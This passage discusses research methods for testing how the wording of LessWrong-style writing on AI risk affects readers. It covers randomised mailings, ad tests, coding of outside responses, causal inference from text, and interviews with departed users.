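Randomised mailings and adverts test wording directly on people who are not paid to read it. A campaign group could split its mailing list at random, send each half a different version of the same appeal, and count signatures, donations and requests to leave the list. Requests to leave are especially valuable because they are active rejections. But response rates are so low that the lists have to be very large. Detecting a fall in responses from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent takes about 35,000 people per version. People on a campaign's list have also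 shown some sympathy already, and those who do not respond may be irritated, bored or behind on their email.

Online adverts reach strangers more easily, but advertising platforms tend to show each advert to the people they expect to respond. Two versions can therefore reach different audiences, and a difference in clicks may come from the audience instead of the words. Researchers would need a platform that assigns people to groups at random, keeps them there, and reports results for everyone in each group, including those who never saw the advert. Clicks are also weak evidence of receptivity, since people may click on an outrageous sentence only to mock it.

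Text coding uses what outsiders have already written. Researchers could collect book reviews, news articles and social media posts that respond to LessWrong's writers, and have two people independently mark each objection as being about the claim, the presentation or the speaker. How often the two agree would show how reliable the categories are. Counting every response in a defined collection would improve on the anecdotes, but it would still miss readers who were put off and wrote nothing.

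Some researchers also try to infer causes from such material. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) sets out a method for estimating, without an experiment, how a property of language affects readers, and lists several unsolved problems. One is a lack of overlap, which would be serious here. If nearly every text that gives a 95 per cent chance of doom is also long, full of jargon and by the same few authors, there are hardly any otherwise similar texts without that estimate to compare them with, and statistical adjustment can't make up for the lack.

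Interviews with people who left could reveal reasons that don't appear in the quantitative data. LessWrong's administrators could draw a random sample of accounts that became inactive within a month of joining, and a similar sample of accounts that stayed active. An interviewer from outside the community would first ask people to describe their last few visits, and mention tone only near the end. The comparison is needed because people who stayed may have found the style just as irritating. Some people who left will have forgotten why, or will give a more flattering reason than the real one. The interviews would also miss anyone who never opened an account.
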